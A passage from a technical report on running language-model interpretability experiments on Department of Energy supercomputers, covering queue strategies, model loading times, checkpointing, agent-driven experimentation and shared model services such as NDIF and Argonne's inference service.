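Few people can use AmSC so far. Childers reported in May 2026 that access was limited to the department's laboratories. By September, according to American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was open only to teams that were in the first phase of a Genesis Mission funding call and had approval to use AmSC's model gateway.

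Interpretability isn't an obvious fit for its goals. American Science Cloud's *AmSC November Webinar Slides* list nine challenges in discovery science, energy and national security, including fusion power, the electric grid and new quantum algorithms, but none is about understanding AI models. A group could more easily join as part of a larger project. According to American Science Cloud's *AmSC January Webinar Part2 Slides*, the platform supports teams from several laboratories that build AI models for particular sciences, and early "seed" projects that "pressure-test" data, models and workflows. Checking whether a fusion model relies on real physics or a quirk of its training data would be a reasonable pressure test.

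### Whether interpretability can claim the same urgency

Interpretability research resembles the telescope case in that the result of each run determines the next run, so a slow result delays the whole study.

But a language model's weights will be the same tomorrow. A delay slows the researcher down, whereas the astronomer loses an observation that may be impossible to repeat. Many other users, including anyone debugging a simulation, could also say that they work faster with immediate results. Two nodes are only 0.02% of Frontier, but a facility that accepted this argument from one small project would find it hard to refuse the many others that could make it.

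A project has a better case for realtime access when work outside it is time-sensitive. Suppose a group is training a model on 256 Perlmutter nodes and the model's behavior suddenly changes. An interpretability researcher might be able to tell from the latest checkpoint whether a fault in the training data caused the change. Each hour of waiting uses another 256 node-hours on a run that may be worthless, while the diagnosis might need only one node. Interpreting a model that chooses measurements during a live experiment would fit the realtime rule even more closely, if scientists needed to know why the model made a choice before acting on it.

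Researchers doing ordinary exploration have a better chance with a priority boost or a reservation, since neither requires an outside experiment. The request should be small and specific, such as two Frontier nodes from 1 to 5 p.m. on three weekdays, and should explain why each run depends on the one before. Reviewers may well ask why the work can't use Perlmutter's interactive class. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't fit on four nodes, but Llama 3.1 405B does, so a researcher studying Llama would need another reason.

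## Working within the wall time: many experiments in one job

Once a job has its nodes, the researcher can run experiments on them without queueing again until the wall time ends. This applies to both live sessions and ordinary batch scripts. The time saved depends on the wait in the queue (*W*), the time to load the model (*L*), the time to run one experiment (*r*) and the time the researcher spends reading the result and choosing the next experiment (*h*).

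### One wait for many experiments

With one experiment per job, each experiment takes *W* + *L* + *r* + *h*. In a job of length *T*, the researcher waits and loads once, so the number of experiments that fit is

(*T* − *L*) / (*r* + *h*)

This example assumes a 3-hour wait, 10 minutes of loading, 1 minute to run each experiment and 4 minutes for the researcher to think after each one. The wait is the least certain of these assumptions. Running one experiment per job then takes 3 hours 15 minutes per experiment, while a two-hour job has room for 22 experiments. The table repeats the calculation for a 10-minute wait, which is plausible when a small job can start through backfill.

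| | 3-hour wait | 10-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment in its own job | 3 h 15 min | 25 min |
| 22 experiments in 22 jobs | 71 h 30 min | 9 h 10 min |
| 22 experiments in one two-hour job | 5 h | 2 h 10 min |

Even with the short wait, the single job is about four times as fast. It avoids 21 waits, which saves three and a half hours in total, and 21 loads, which saves another three and a half hours.

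A two-hour job fits into fewer backfill gaps than an 11-minute one, so it will probably wait longer. But if the short jobs wait 10 minutes each, the two-hour job could wait more than seven hours and still finish its 22 experiments as soon as the short jobs would.

With a model that fills two nodes, the two-hour job uses 4 node-hours. Loading takes about 0.3 of them and the experiments take about 0.7. The nodes sit idle for the other 2.9 or so, almost three-quarters of the charge, while the researcher thinks.

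Running 22 separate jobs would use more, about 8 node-hours, because each job has to load the model again, even though no nodes are held while the researcher thinks. Holding the nodes through a pause generally uses less node time than reloading if the pause is shorter than the loading time. A researcher going to lunch should usually end the job, unless the next wait in the queue is likely to be long.

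For a small model that loads in seconds, separate jobs use fewer node-hours. On one node, the 22 experiments would use about 0.4 node-hours as separate jobs and 2 as a single session. The session is still worth using, because it avoids 21 queue waits and adds only 1.6 node-hours.

The program can also work through a list of planned runs whenever it has no request from the researcher. If a patched batch takes ten seconds, the program can run about 500 batches during the 88 minutes the researcher spends thinking. A new request would wait at most ten seconds for the current batch to finish.

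### Measured loading times

The 10-minute loading time is a round number, and measured times range from seconds to more than half an hour. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues loaded Llama 3.1 70B in 43.6 seconds on their own cluster, and patching then took 2.0 seconds. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the time to load weights is proportional to their size. If the 43.6-second load scaled the same way, Llama 3.1 405B would load in a little over four minutes.

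Getting a model ready takes far longer on Aurora. *ExaServe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sets up language models inside Aurora jobs. Llama 3.1 405B, with each copy split across two nodes, took 31 to 38 minutes before it could answer a request. Reading the weights from the shared file system took 22 to 27 minutes, and starting the software took another 8 to 13.

This load time is about twice the upper end of the earlier 4-to-17-minute estimate, and it makes Aurora's one-hour debug queue a poor place to explore this model. The 12 debug jobs that the study plan needs for exploration would spend 6 to 7.5 hours in total loading the model. In the capacity queue, a job could load the model once and keep it in memory for days.

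| Model and hardware | Loading time | Experiments in 1 hour | Experiments in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' cluster | 44 s | 11 | 23 |
| Assumed above | 10 min | 10 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two Aurora nodes | 31–38 min | 4–5 | 16–17 |

The Aurora figure could probably come down. It stayed about the same whether Wang and colleagues started 2 copies or 128, so competition for the file system doesn't seem to be the main cause. Each node was reading only about 0.3 GB per second, while ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports 600 GB per second from an eighth of the servers in DAOS, another of Aurora's storage systems. This suggests that the storage hardware isn't the limit, although the benchmark imitates the reading and writing done during training, and two nodes could not take in data that fast.

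Large models start faster elsewhere. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured startup times of about 5 minutes for models above 400 billion parameters on GPU servers. Their software started models up to 7.2 times as fast as standard programs by launching processes in parallel and merging many small reads into large ones. They tested it on NVIDIA GPUs, which neither Frontier nor Aurora has.

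Reading the weights may account for little of a small model's startup time. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds to start from a local drive, and reading the weights took only 6.9 of those seconds. Compiling code for the GPU took 24.4 seconds, and most of the rest was other setup. Much of that work prepares the program to serve many requests quickly. A library for interventions can skip some of it, which may be why Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues could load an 8-billion-parameter model in six seconds.

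None of these measurements comes from Frontier, so a researcher there still has to time a load before choosing a wall time.

### From the first test to the next job

The procedure for a job that runs many experiments has seven steps:

1. Run the complete script on a small model.
2. Copy the weights to the nodes' own storage if the job will read them more than once.
3. Load the model.
4. Keep the program running and feed it experiments.
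5. Save each result as soon as it exists.
6. Write a checkpoint when the scheduler warns that time is short.
7. Continue in another job that depends on this one.

The small-model test should use the same script, folders and output format as the real job. It should also include a deliberate early stop, because otherwise the code that saves and resumes work is the least likely to be tested.

Copying the weights first helps when the program may crash and reload, or when many nodes need the same files. Wang and colleagues found that having 256 Aurora nodes each read an 8-billion-parameter model from the file system added more than ten minutes. They avoided this by reading the model once and broadcasting it to every node's memory. Copying first doesn't help a job that loads the weights once on two nodes, because the copy itself has to read them from the shared file system.

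On Frontier, `sbcast` copies a file to the drives of every node in the job. OLCF recommends checking that the copy succeeded, because a failed copy can leave partial files that cause confusing errors later. For a model split across two nodes, `sbcast` sends both halves to both nodes, which takes about twice as long as sending each node only its own half. On Aurora, the researcher may not need to download the weights, because ALCF's example vLLM setup points to a shared folder of model weights.

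Loading a model a second time in the same job can be quick even without deliberately copying its files. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model started in about 11 seconds when the node's ordinary memory still held its files from an earlier read, while the first start took about 18 times as long. The speedup requires the files to fit in memory. Half of Llama 3.1 405B is about 405 GB, so it might just fit in a Frontier node's 512 GB.

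A shared folder is a simple way to send experiments to a running program. The researcher writes a small file that specifies the prompts, layer and word position to patch. The program checks the folder every second, runs any experiments it finds and saves the results in the same folder. If the model is split across nodes, one process reads the file and passes its contents to the others. The researcher can write the files from a login node, and a dropped connection doesn't stop the job.

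*StickyInvoc* (Phung and Thain, 2026) measured how much time a program saves by keeping its model loaded. The program used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to check about 150,000 factual claims on 20 GPUs, in batches of 100. Loading the model from the shared file system for every batch took 10,400 seconds in total. Keeping the files on each node's disk cut this to 5,300 seconds, and keeping the model in GPU memory cut it to 2,900.

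The difference was much larger with one claim at a time, which is closer to how a researcher explores. Reloading the model from local disk then took 141,100 seconds, compared with 3,300 when the model stayed in memory. Phung and Thain's software works only with models that fit on one node, so a researcher with a larger model has to build equivalent software.

Scripts need to write results to the shared file system as they produce them. Most patching experiments produce only a few numbers, so appending one line per experiment to a file is enough. Files on a Frontier node's own drive have to be copied off before the job ends. ALCF streams a job's printed output to its destination while the job runs, so the researcher can spot an error within minutes and cancel the job.

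### Stopping cleanly and continuing

On Frontier and Perlmutter, the option `--signal=USR1@300` makes Slurm send a signal to the program 300 seconds before the wall time ends. With `B:` in front of `USR1`, only the batch script receives the signal, so the script has to pass it on to the program. On Aurora, a user can send a signal by hand with `qsig`. On any machine, a program can also check the elapsed time and stop itself.

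The warning has to be long enough to finish the current experiment and save. During exploration, the model's weights don't change, so the checkpoint is just a list of completed experiments. But training the million-feature autoencoder requires saving about 550 GB, which would take more than four and a half minutes at 2 GB per second, so a ten-minute warning would be safer. Regular checkpoints are still necessary because a node can fail without warning.

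Slurm's `-d` option makes one job wait for another. With `afterok`, the second job starts only if the first finishes without an error, so it never starts if Slurm stops the first at its time limit. With `afterany`, the second job starts however the first one ended, but a bug can then crash every job in the chain. It works best to have the program catch the time-limit warning, save its work and exit normally, with the next job set to `afterok`. ALCF lists an `afterok` dependency for PBS too.

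Under Slurm's usual rules, a job that depends on another doesn't gain priority while it waits for that job to finish, so it may then have to queue for almost as long as a newly submitted job. Parts of a sweep that don't need each other's results should therefore go into the queue as independent jobs.

Longer jobs are better when a queue allows them, because the model has to be loaded fewer times. In Frontier's default class, a two-node job can run for two hours. If loading takes 35 minutes, as on Aurora, each job has 85 minutes left, so the 11-hour patching sweep of Llama 3.1 405B needs eight jobs. Loading the model eight times would use about 9 node-hours, compared with 22 for the sweep itself. One job in the extended partition would load the model once, using just over 1 node-hour.

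### Running experiments side by side

When experiments are independent, one job can run several at once. The right method depends on how much of a node each one needs.

If an experiment fits on one GPU, OLCF recommends a single `srun` command that starts eight processes per node, one for each GPU. OLCF calls this the fastest and most reliable method, and says it scales to the whole machine. Each process can use its number to pick its share of the list of experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one Frontier node can run eight parts of a sweep at once.

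If each experiment needs a full node or more, the script can start several `srun` commands in the background and wait for them all to finish. Every `srun` contacts the Slurm controller that all of Frontier's users share, and too many at once can make `sbatch` and `squeue` hang for everyone. OLCF doesn't recommend more than 100 at a time.

For longer lists, OLCF suggests Flux, a small scheduler that runs inside the job and gives the researcher a private queue. Flux starts the next task whenever a node is free, so one slow task doesn't delay the rest. In OLCF's test, submitting 500 single-node tasks took two minutes.

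All three methods load the model again for each new process, so they work best when each process loads it once and then runs hundreds of experiments.

### Turning exploration into a planned sweep

A sweep needs a list written in advance, with each line giving a layer, a word position, a pair of prompts and perhaps a feature to switch off. Argonne's inference service already handles text requests this way. Its batch mode, described in *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025), starts a dedicated job, loads the model and works through a file with one request per line. In the service's first ten months, 49 such batches contained 4.6 million requests, or about 94,000 per model load.

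Planning experiments in advance is often worthwhile because it avoids several rounds of deciding what to run next, though it uses more computing. For example, a search that repeatedly halves the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would take seven rounds to find the layer where the model represents the Eiffel Tower. Patching all 126 layers takes 21 minutes at ten seconds each and requires no decisions along the way.

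The trade-off gets worse when one question leads to another. For example, the researcher may also want to know which part of the layer carries the information. Each layer of this model has 128 attention heads, which move information between words, and one block of neurons, so there are 129 parts to test.

| Approach | Patches | Time on two nodes | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the layer, look, then test its parts | 255 | 43 min | 1.4 |
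| Test every part of every layer | 16,254 | 45 h | 90 |
| Test the parts of the three strongest layers automatically | 513 | 86 min | 2.9 |

A researcher who looks at the results between steps needs to run 255 patches (126 + 129). Planning everything in advance takes 16,254 (126 × 129), and adding a third question, such as which word each head reads from, would multiply that total again.

The last row of the table shows a useful compromise. The program finds the three layers with the largest effect and then tests their parts, with no human decision in between. It takes twice as long as the search with a researcher watching, but it can run at night.

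A script that runs many experiments in one job can miss results that nobody thought to look for. For example, the model might answer "Italy" instead of "Rome" after a patch, which would suggest that the layer holds the country separately from the city. A script that records only the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" would miss this. Saving the model's ten most likely answers for each patch would catch it and take almost no space.

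Saving activations also lets the researcher study new questions later on a laptop without another job, although any new intervention still needs the full model. For a ten-token prompt, the activations from all 126 layers take up about 41 MB, so 100 pairs of prompts need about 8 GB.

Switching off each of the 131,072 features in the smaller autoencoder would take 15 days at ten seconds each, so a sweep needs to test only selected features. Only a few features are active on any one word. If 100 are active at "Tower", testing just those takes 17 minutes.

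A large sweep will also produce some striking results by chance. If one patch in a thousand has a large effect for no interesting reason, testing every part of every layer gives about 16 false leads. It makes sense to set some prompts aside before the sweep and use them to check the results.

### AI agents as experimenters

An AI agent can write the experiment, submit the job, read the result and choose the next run. This replaces the researcher's thinking time with the agent's, but the agent's jobs still wait in the same queue as the researcher's would.

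The benefit of thinking quickly therefore depends on how many experiments an agent runs in each job. If the agent cuts *h* from 4 minutes to 24 seconds, a two-hour job has room for 78 experiments instead of 22. With one experiment per job and a three-hour wait, the same cut would only reduce the time per experiment, including the wait, from 3 hours 15 minutes to 3 hours 11 minutes.

An agent can be slow too, because its thinking time is roughly the number of tokens it writes times the time per token. On Aurora, Wang and colleagues measured about 0.024 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B and 0.23 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens between experiments, the small model takes 24 seconds and the large one takes almost 4 minutes, about as long as the researcher in the example. The large model would also need two more nodes. A faster model outside the facility could avoid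 this problem, if the facility allows the connection.

Agents can also use a job that starts at 3 a.m., so the researcher can accept whatever start time the scheduler offers. The formula leaves out this advantage. A 24-hour job in Frontier's extended partition also becomes practical, and with the times above, it would have room for about 1,000 experiments.

Supercomputer users are already preparing for this kind of work. Wang and colleagues say that scientists already use language models as agents that steer experiments, and they give runs with many agents as one reason to put thousands of model copies on a machine like Aurora. Their tests measured how fast the models responded, so they don't show whether an agent would choose good interpretability experiments. Running a thousand badly chosen experiments would mainly produce more false leads.

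An agent also needs limits that a person might not. If it keeps resubmitting a crashing job, it could quickly fill the 100 places a user has in Frontier's queue, and every failed run would be charged. A sensible setup limits the agent to one job at a time and a fixed number of node-hours, makes it stop after two identical errors, and gives it access to the debug class only for debugging.

### Common failures and their signs

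The most frustrating failure is a bug that stops a job within a minute of starting, after it has waited hours in the queue. `sacct` shows a very short run time and an error code. The job uses very little of the allocation, but the researcher has to wait in the queue again.

Jobs often end in errors on these machines. Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva, in *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*, recorded activity on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, every hour during 2020 and 2021. Of about 1.8 million jobs, 40% ended with an error code. Some of these may have done useful work before they stopped. But if 40% of attempts failed at the start and every attempt waited three hours in the queue, each success would take an average of five hours of queueing instead of three.

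Testing on a small model prevents many of these failures. If the program also catches errors in individual experiments, a misspelled layer name produces an error message in the results file and the model stays loaded. Failures to load the model are easier to fix in a live session.

When a job loses results at the time limit, Slurm lists it as `TIMEOUT`, and the output file is empty or stops partway through. This usually happens because the program keeps its results in memory and writes them at the end. An 11-hour sweep in a 10-hour job would then lose everything, despite having finished more than 90% of the work.

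Production work in a debug class is harder to recognize, because the job runs normally. Two warning signs are output from debug jobs in a paper's results folder and a script that chains debug jobs. Once the code works, the experiments belong in another class.

Some users avoid the queue by computing on login nodes. Wilkinson and colleagues found that 549 people, 28% of Summit's users in those two years, ran scientific programs on the login nodes that kept a processor more than 90% busy. Most of the programs ran for less than an hour, and Wilkinson and colleagues treated those as tests. But 41 people ran such programs without ever submitting a job.

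Summit limited each user to one GPU on a login node and stopped programs after eight hours of processor time, but these limits reset with each new login. Two users got around them by logging in repeatedly, and held half of the login nodes' GPUs for about 84 hours.

The study doesn't explain why people did this, but avoiding the wait is an obvious motive. Interpretability researchers may be more tempted than most, since Summit's login nodes had GPUs with 16 GB of memory, enough to load a 1.5-billion-parameter model and run the whole search for the Eiffel Tower's layer in a few minutes.

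Running many processes on the login nodes can slow work for everyone else who is logged in. When more than 3,000 user processes ran on Summit's login nodes for over three hours, writing a test file slowed to as little as 42 MB per second. Work on the compute nodes also affects the file system, so the login nodes may not have caused all of the slowdown. At 42 MB per second, copying the 16 GB of weights for an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than six minutes.

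## Using a shared model that is already loaded

In an interactive session, the nodes sit mostly idle while the researcher reads and thinks. If five researchers explore the same model in separate jobs, each job loads its own copy and leaves its own GPUs mostly idle. A shared service keeps one copy in memory and runs everyone's experiments on it. Each experiment is a short request to a program that is already running, so it doesn't wait in the batch queue.

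### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives interpretability researchers access to shared models that are already loaded. Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The National Science Foundation funds it, not the Department of Energy. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reported a $9 million award in 2024 and a plan to use a new machine, DeltaAI. The service now runs on Delta, an older NCSA supercomputer, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

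In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40 GPUs each. That is a small part of Delta, which has eight such H200 nodes and 100 such A40 nodes, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*. The H200 node has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit form and leave 318 GB free. Each A40 node has 192 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model.

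NDIF described Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". The H200 node's GPUs can't hold both warm models at once, even with DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits, but the node's 2 TB of ordinary memory can. "Warm" therefore probably means that the weights are stored nearby and loaded onto the GPUs when someone requests the model. Users can also have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints saved during a model's training, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

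Access is free, but NDIF gives two descriptions of who can use the service. In *Get Started*, it tells users to register for a key and calls all the models "open for public use". Elsewhere, it limits the computing resources to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone with neither should ask NDIF before planning a study around the service.

### One experiment from laptop to result

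Researchers send experiments to NDIF with NNsight, the same library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed on local models. Suppose a researcher wants to run the Eiffel Tower patch on Llama 3.1 405B. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the path of such a request, which has six steps:

1. The researcher writes the patch in Python, inside a block that starts with `model.trace`, and adds the option `remote=True`. The laptop has an outline of the model but none of its weights.
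2. NNsight records the operations in the block without running them. The record is an intervention graph, which lists each operation and the values that pass between them.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the first of the processes that hold the model.
4. That process sends the whole graph to the others, each of which holds a slice of the weights.
5. The processes run the model. When they reach layer 16, they copy the activations from "Tower" to "Colosseum", as the graph specifies, and continue from the changed values.
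6. NDIF collects the results, and NNsight downloads the ones the researcher marked with `.save()`.

The model's own computation is also a graph of operations and values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues join the two graphs with "getters", which carry a value from the model to the researcher's operations, and "setters", which carry a value back. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't use activations from layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because layer 16 has already finished by then, so that experiment takes two runs.

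Download time depends largely on what the researcher saves. A researcher who saves only the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" downloads a single number. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, one layer's activations for 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens would take 17 seconds to download, and activations from all 126 layers would take 37 minutes.

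That test compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at running a model normally. NDIF was much faster at patching, because with Petals the activations have to go to the researcher's computer to be changed and then back again.

Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) built a copy of NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and opened it to 16 interpretability researchers for six weeks. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. Users asked for compressed results and a way to run several steps in one request, such as selecting the strongest activations and then analyzing them on the server.

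### Keeping users apart

NDIF applies each intervention only during the run it was submitted with, so one researcher's patch doesn't change another's results. Experiments that edit weights use a copy, so the stored model doesn't change. For models with restricted licenses, NNsight has to download the model's outline from Hugging Face, the website that distributes most open-weight models, and the download fails unless the developer has approved the user.

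A single user can separate experiments in a similar way. According to PyPI's *nnsight*, which describes the November 2026 version of the library, a researcher can put several prompts in one run, and the code for each prompt can access only that prompt's rows of the activations.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this design with Garçon, an internal system at the AI company Anthropic. Garçon lets researchers run any code inside the model's program. This is more flexible but makes sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

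Users still compete for time. The German service handled requests in order of arrival, so a long request delayed everyone behind it. Heithoff and colleagues also report occasional freezes, and crashes when a model was spread over several GPUs. A crash on a shared model interrupts everyone using it, whereas a crash in a private job only forces one researcher to reload the model.

### Speed compared with exclusive nodes

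Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a node reserved for one researcher. On each, they patched activations for a batch of 32 sentences in Meta's OPT language models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On the reserved node, loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the service had already loaded the models. Sending the request and receiving the result added roughly the same delay for every model size. NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

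Patching is probably faster remotely because the comparison includes some of the work of getting the model ready, which is needed on an exclusive node but not on NDIF. The constant delay of running remotely can only slow patching down. If the comparison does include that work, the 3-billion threshold applies to someone who loads a model for one experiment. A researcher who already has a model in memory on their own nodes would gain little from sending the next experiment to NDIF.

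The comparison also leaves out the batch queue. If a job waited even ten minutes for a node, NDIF would return the first result sooner for every model in the test. But the test doesn't show how long requests take when many people are using the service.

### Whether access is what holds researchers back

NDIF's developers argue that researchers study small models because large ones are too hard to run. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, project leader Bau (2024) puts the limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. The main evidence is the survey of 184 papers, which found that 60.6% of the recent ones studied only models with low scores on the MMLU exam. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the papers from a 2024 review of the field and estimated some models' scores from those of similar models. Small models have improved much since then, so a survey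 today could find fewer papers limited to weak models even if researchers used large models no more often.

The German pilot suggests that easier access alone would not move most interpretability work to models the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Its 16 users had free access to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to versions of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion. They mostly used the two smaller models and only occasionally the largest. Some asked for larger models, but requests for new ones centered on compact models such as Qwen and Gemma. The pilot was small and short, however, and people may have started with small models to learn the software.

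About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, and another third estimated 30–50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people responded, and their percentages could have come from as few as six respondents.

### Argonne's inference service

The Department of Energy already has a shared model service, but it is meant for work other than interpretability research. Argonne announced the service on 26 May 2026 (Collins, 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*), though it had been running since July 2024. *Deploying AI Inference Services at ALCF* (Tanikanti, Uram and colleagues, 2025) reported that the service had about 220 users and had handled about 10 million requests by December 2025. The most common use was generating synthetic data.

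Salim, in *ALCF Inference Service*, listed four machines in August 2026:

| Machine | Nodes for the service | Processors per node | GPU memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 10 | 8 NVIDIA A100 | 320 GB |
| Metis | 6 | 16 SambaNova accelerators | not a GPU machine |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 NVIDIA B200 | 1,440 GB |
| Tara | 672 | 4 NVIDIA GH200 | 384 GB |

Tara would be much larger than the other three systems, but Salim explains how requests reach only Sophia, Metis and Minerva, so Tara may not have been handling any yet. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* reported that the service also uses Aurora, whereas ALCF names only dedicated systems and describes Aurora as working alongside them.

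The catalog includes models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and NVIDIA, and Argonne's own AuroraGPT. On Sophia, five nodes keep popular models loaded at all times, and the other five load the remaining models as users request them. ALCF warns that the first request to an inactive model may take 10 to 15 minutes. The service unloads a model loaded on request after two hours without use. Llama 3.1 405B may need loading, and in 16-bit form it would take up three of Sophia's ordinary nodes.

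For these cold starts, the service submits a job to the batch queue, and the user's request waits until that job gets its nodes. The models on Sophia's five dedicated nodes and on Metis are always ready.

Anyone with an Argonne or ALCF account can log in, and ALCF's *AI Inference* says that researchers at other department laboratories can request access. An interpretability group with a project on Aurora could therefore use the service, but it couldn't run the Eiffel Tower patch there. ALCF and Salim list ways to request chat replies, text completions and embeddings, but none to read or change activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. It comes from the output of a model made for that purpose, so the user can't use it to read activations from a chosen layer.

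The service could still help with other parts of a study. Researchers often label the features of a sparse autoencoder by showing a language model the passages that activate each feature and asking for a short description. The smaller autoencoder in the study plan has 131,072 features, so the requests would fit in one file for Argonne's batch mode, which accepts up to 150,000. In ALCF's sample output, 100,000 requests took 7.7 hours. At that rate, labeling all the features would take about ten hours. The service could also run an AI agent that chooses experiments, leaving the researcher's own nodes free for the model under study.

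Sending requests through Argonne's servers adds a delay, but it hardly matters for this kind of use. With one request arriving per second, Tanikanti and colleagues measured a median of 9.2 seconds through the service and 3.0 seconds directly. When 1,000 requests arrived at once, the service was faster, at 46.9 seconds compared with 80.2 directly, because it sends requests to the model at a rate the model can handle.

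### What a department facility would need

To offer a service like NDIF's, a facility would need nodes that stay available, software that accepts experiments as well as text, and permission to run users' interventions in a shared program.

The nodes are more an organizational problem than a technical one. Heithoff and colleagues tried to run their service on a university supercomputer and concluded that jobs with a time limit are "incompatible with persistent APIs", meaning services that must always be available. NDIF has evidently solved this on Delta, which is also a batch machine, but it doesn't explain how. NCSA may have taken the nodes out of the queue or set up a long reservation. ACCESS, the National Science Foundation program that allocates time on Delta, lists advance reservations and support for "science gateways", which are web services that run on a supercomputer. DeltaAI goes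 further and sets aside resources for persistent services, according to NCSA's *System Architecture*.

Argonne reserves 10 of Sophia's 24 nodes for inference, which shows that a Department of Energy facility can also host a shared model. Oak Ridge could run such a service on the Kubernetes part of Lux, where a single node could serve the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That version is too large for NDIF's H200 node.

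A group could also run a small version of NDIF from ordinary jobs, because its software is free to copy. On Perlmutter, each 48-hour job could load the model while the previous job was still answering requests, so colleagues on the same project would have uninterrupted access if the next job started in time. This would work less well on Frontier, where the extended partition allows only one 24-hour job at a time. The service would stop each day until the next job started and loaded the model.

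The software should need moderate changes. Heithoff and colleagues moved the core of NDIF to AMD GPUs, the brand in Frontier and Lux, and most of the code worked with minor adjustments. Packaging it was harder because NDIF uses Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs, and the university's supercomputer didn't allow Docker because it requires administrator rights. They had to rewrite much of the setup for Apptainer, an alternative that doesn't need those rights. Their tests didn't cover Intel GPUs, which Aurora uses.

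Argonne may need the least work to support interventions on a shared model. Its Sophia system already serves models with vLLM, which PyPI lists among the programs that NNsight supports, so the facility could in principle add interventions to those models.

### Reviewing users' code

Frontier's users can run whatever code they like under their own accounts, usually on nodes that nobody else is using. A shared model puts many people's experiments in one program, where a flaw could reveal one user's data to another or stop the model for everyone.

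Argonne's service currently runs only functions that its administrators have registered in advance, and users can't contact the machines behind it directly. Intervention graphs might fit this rule. The administrators could register a single function that runs graphs, and each user's graph would be data for that function, much as a prompt is now. Reviewers would have to check the operations that a graph may contain. That list is long but finite, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count 217 basic operations.

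The protections in the original paper depend on users sending only a graph. PyPI describes the current version of NNsight as letting users write "ordinary Python" and doesn't mention a graph. A facility would need to find out what the current software transmits and runs before relying on those protections.

Weight theft is a smaller worry for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it would matter for a model that a laboratory trained on restricted data. Bau suggests limiting how much data users can download, so that copying a very large model would take many months and be easy to notice. This limit would also affect researchers who want to save activations in bulk.

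### Idle nodes and the node-hours saved

A service occupies its nodes even when no one is sending requests. Keeping Llama 3.1 405B on two Frontier nodes for a year would take 17,520 node-hours, or 730 times the 24 node-hours that the study plan allows for exploration. Two nodes would still be too few to affect whether the facility meets the capability-job mandate.

Whether the service saves node-hours depends on how many researchers would otherwise hold their own sessions at the same time. The estimates below assume a 40-hour working week and two nodes per session:

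| Researchers exploring at once | Separate sessions | Shared model, day and night | Shared model, working hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,160 node-hours a year | 17,520 | 4,460 |
| 4 | 16,640 | 17,520 | 4,460 |
| 10 | 41,600 | 17,520 | 4,460 |

The last column includes about 300 node-hours for loading the model every morning, at the loading speed Wang and colleagues measured on Aurora. A service that runs day and night needs between four and five simultaneous users to break even, while one that releases its nodes at night needs two. Unloading idle models, as Argonne does, has a similar effect.

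One copy of the model could probably serve ten people. A four-hour exploratory session needs about eight minutes of computing, so ten sessions at once would keep the model in use a third of the time. People would sometimes wait a few seconds for someone else's request to finish.

It is less certain that ten people would use a shared model. On its busiest day, the German service received just over 700 requests. At ten seconds each, a high estimate for such small models, those requests would have taken less than two hours. The service also reserved whole GPUs for each model, so GPT-2 used about 1% of a 48 GB GPU's memory and no other model could use the rest. Separate jobs on small models waste memory too, but they release it when they end.

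By these numbers, sharing makes sense for large models with several regular users. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a researcher can get one GPU through Perlmutter's shared class and load the model in seconds, so a service would save little. The numbers don't include time spent in the queue, and for many researchers, avoiding that wait is the better reason to use a shared model.

### Who chooses the models

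Researchers can load any model that fits in their own job, but the operator of a shared service decides which models to offer and for how long. Jetstream, a research cloud that also serves language models, added Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 and removed it less than six months later, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. It offered DeepSeek R1 for 15 months.

Replacing a shared model with a newer one can end an interpretability study, even though it usually helps people who use the model to write code, because the features and layers a researcher has mapped in one model don't carry over to the next. A facility that wanted to support this work would have to keep some old models available after most users had moved on. Loading them on request, as NDIF does, makes this practical. Argonne also considers requests for private deployments, but a private copy brings back the problem of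 idle nodes, which sharing was meant to avoid.

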